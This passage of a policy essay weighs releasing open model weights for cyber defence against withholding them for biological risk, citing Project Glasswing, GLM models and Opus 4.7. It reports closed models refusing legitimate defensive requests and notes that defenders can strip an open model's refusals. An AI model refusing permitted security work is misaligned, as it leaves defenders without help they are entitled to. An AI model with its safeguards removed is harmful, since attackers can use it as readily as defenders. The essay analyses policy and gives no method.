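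Project Glasswing's size strengthens the argument. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need strong hacking tools to protect themselves, a programme with 200 members leaves out nearly all of them. A small charity or a town council can get an open model on the same day as a bank, and defenders can remove the model's refusals so that it doesn't reject their requests for looking suspicious. Refusals by closed models led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 after its break-in.

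However, Glasswing's results show a weakness in the argument, which is that fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Open-source maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting, so another free tool for finding flaws adds to a backlog they can't clear, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and will stay that way without investment.

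The 2,100 patches written with Opus 4.7 suggest that defenders can also get much of the benefit from closed models that anyone can pay to use. Anthropic now lifts some restrictions for security professionals whose work it has verified. The defensive case for publishing the strongest weights weakens if such schemes grow quickly enough to reach ordinary organisations, but strengthens if they stay small or keep turning defenders away.

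The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release weakly supports this case, but only for hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and write the patch. Biology has no equivalent defense, because a model that helps someone make a virus can't make everyone else immune. Even if vaccine developers met their 100-day target, people would be unprotected for more than three months. The argument for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology, at least until DNA screening covers private buyers as well as those with federal grants.
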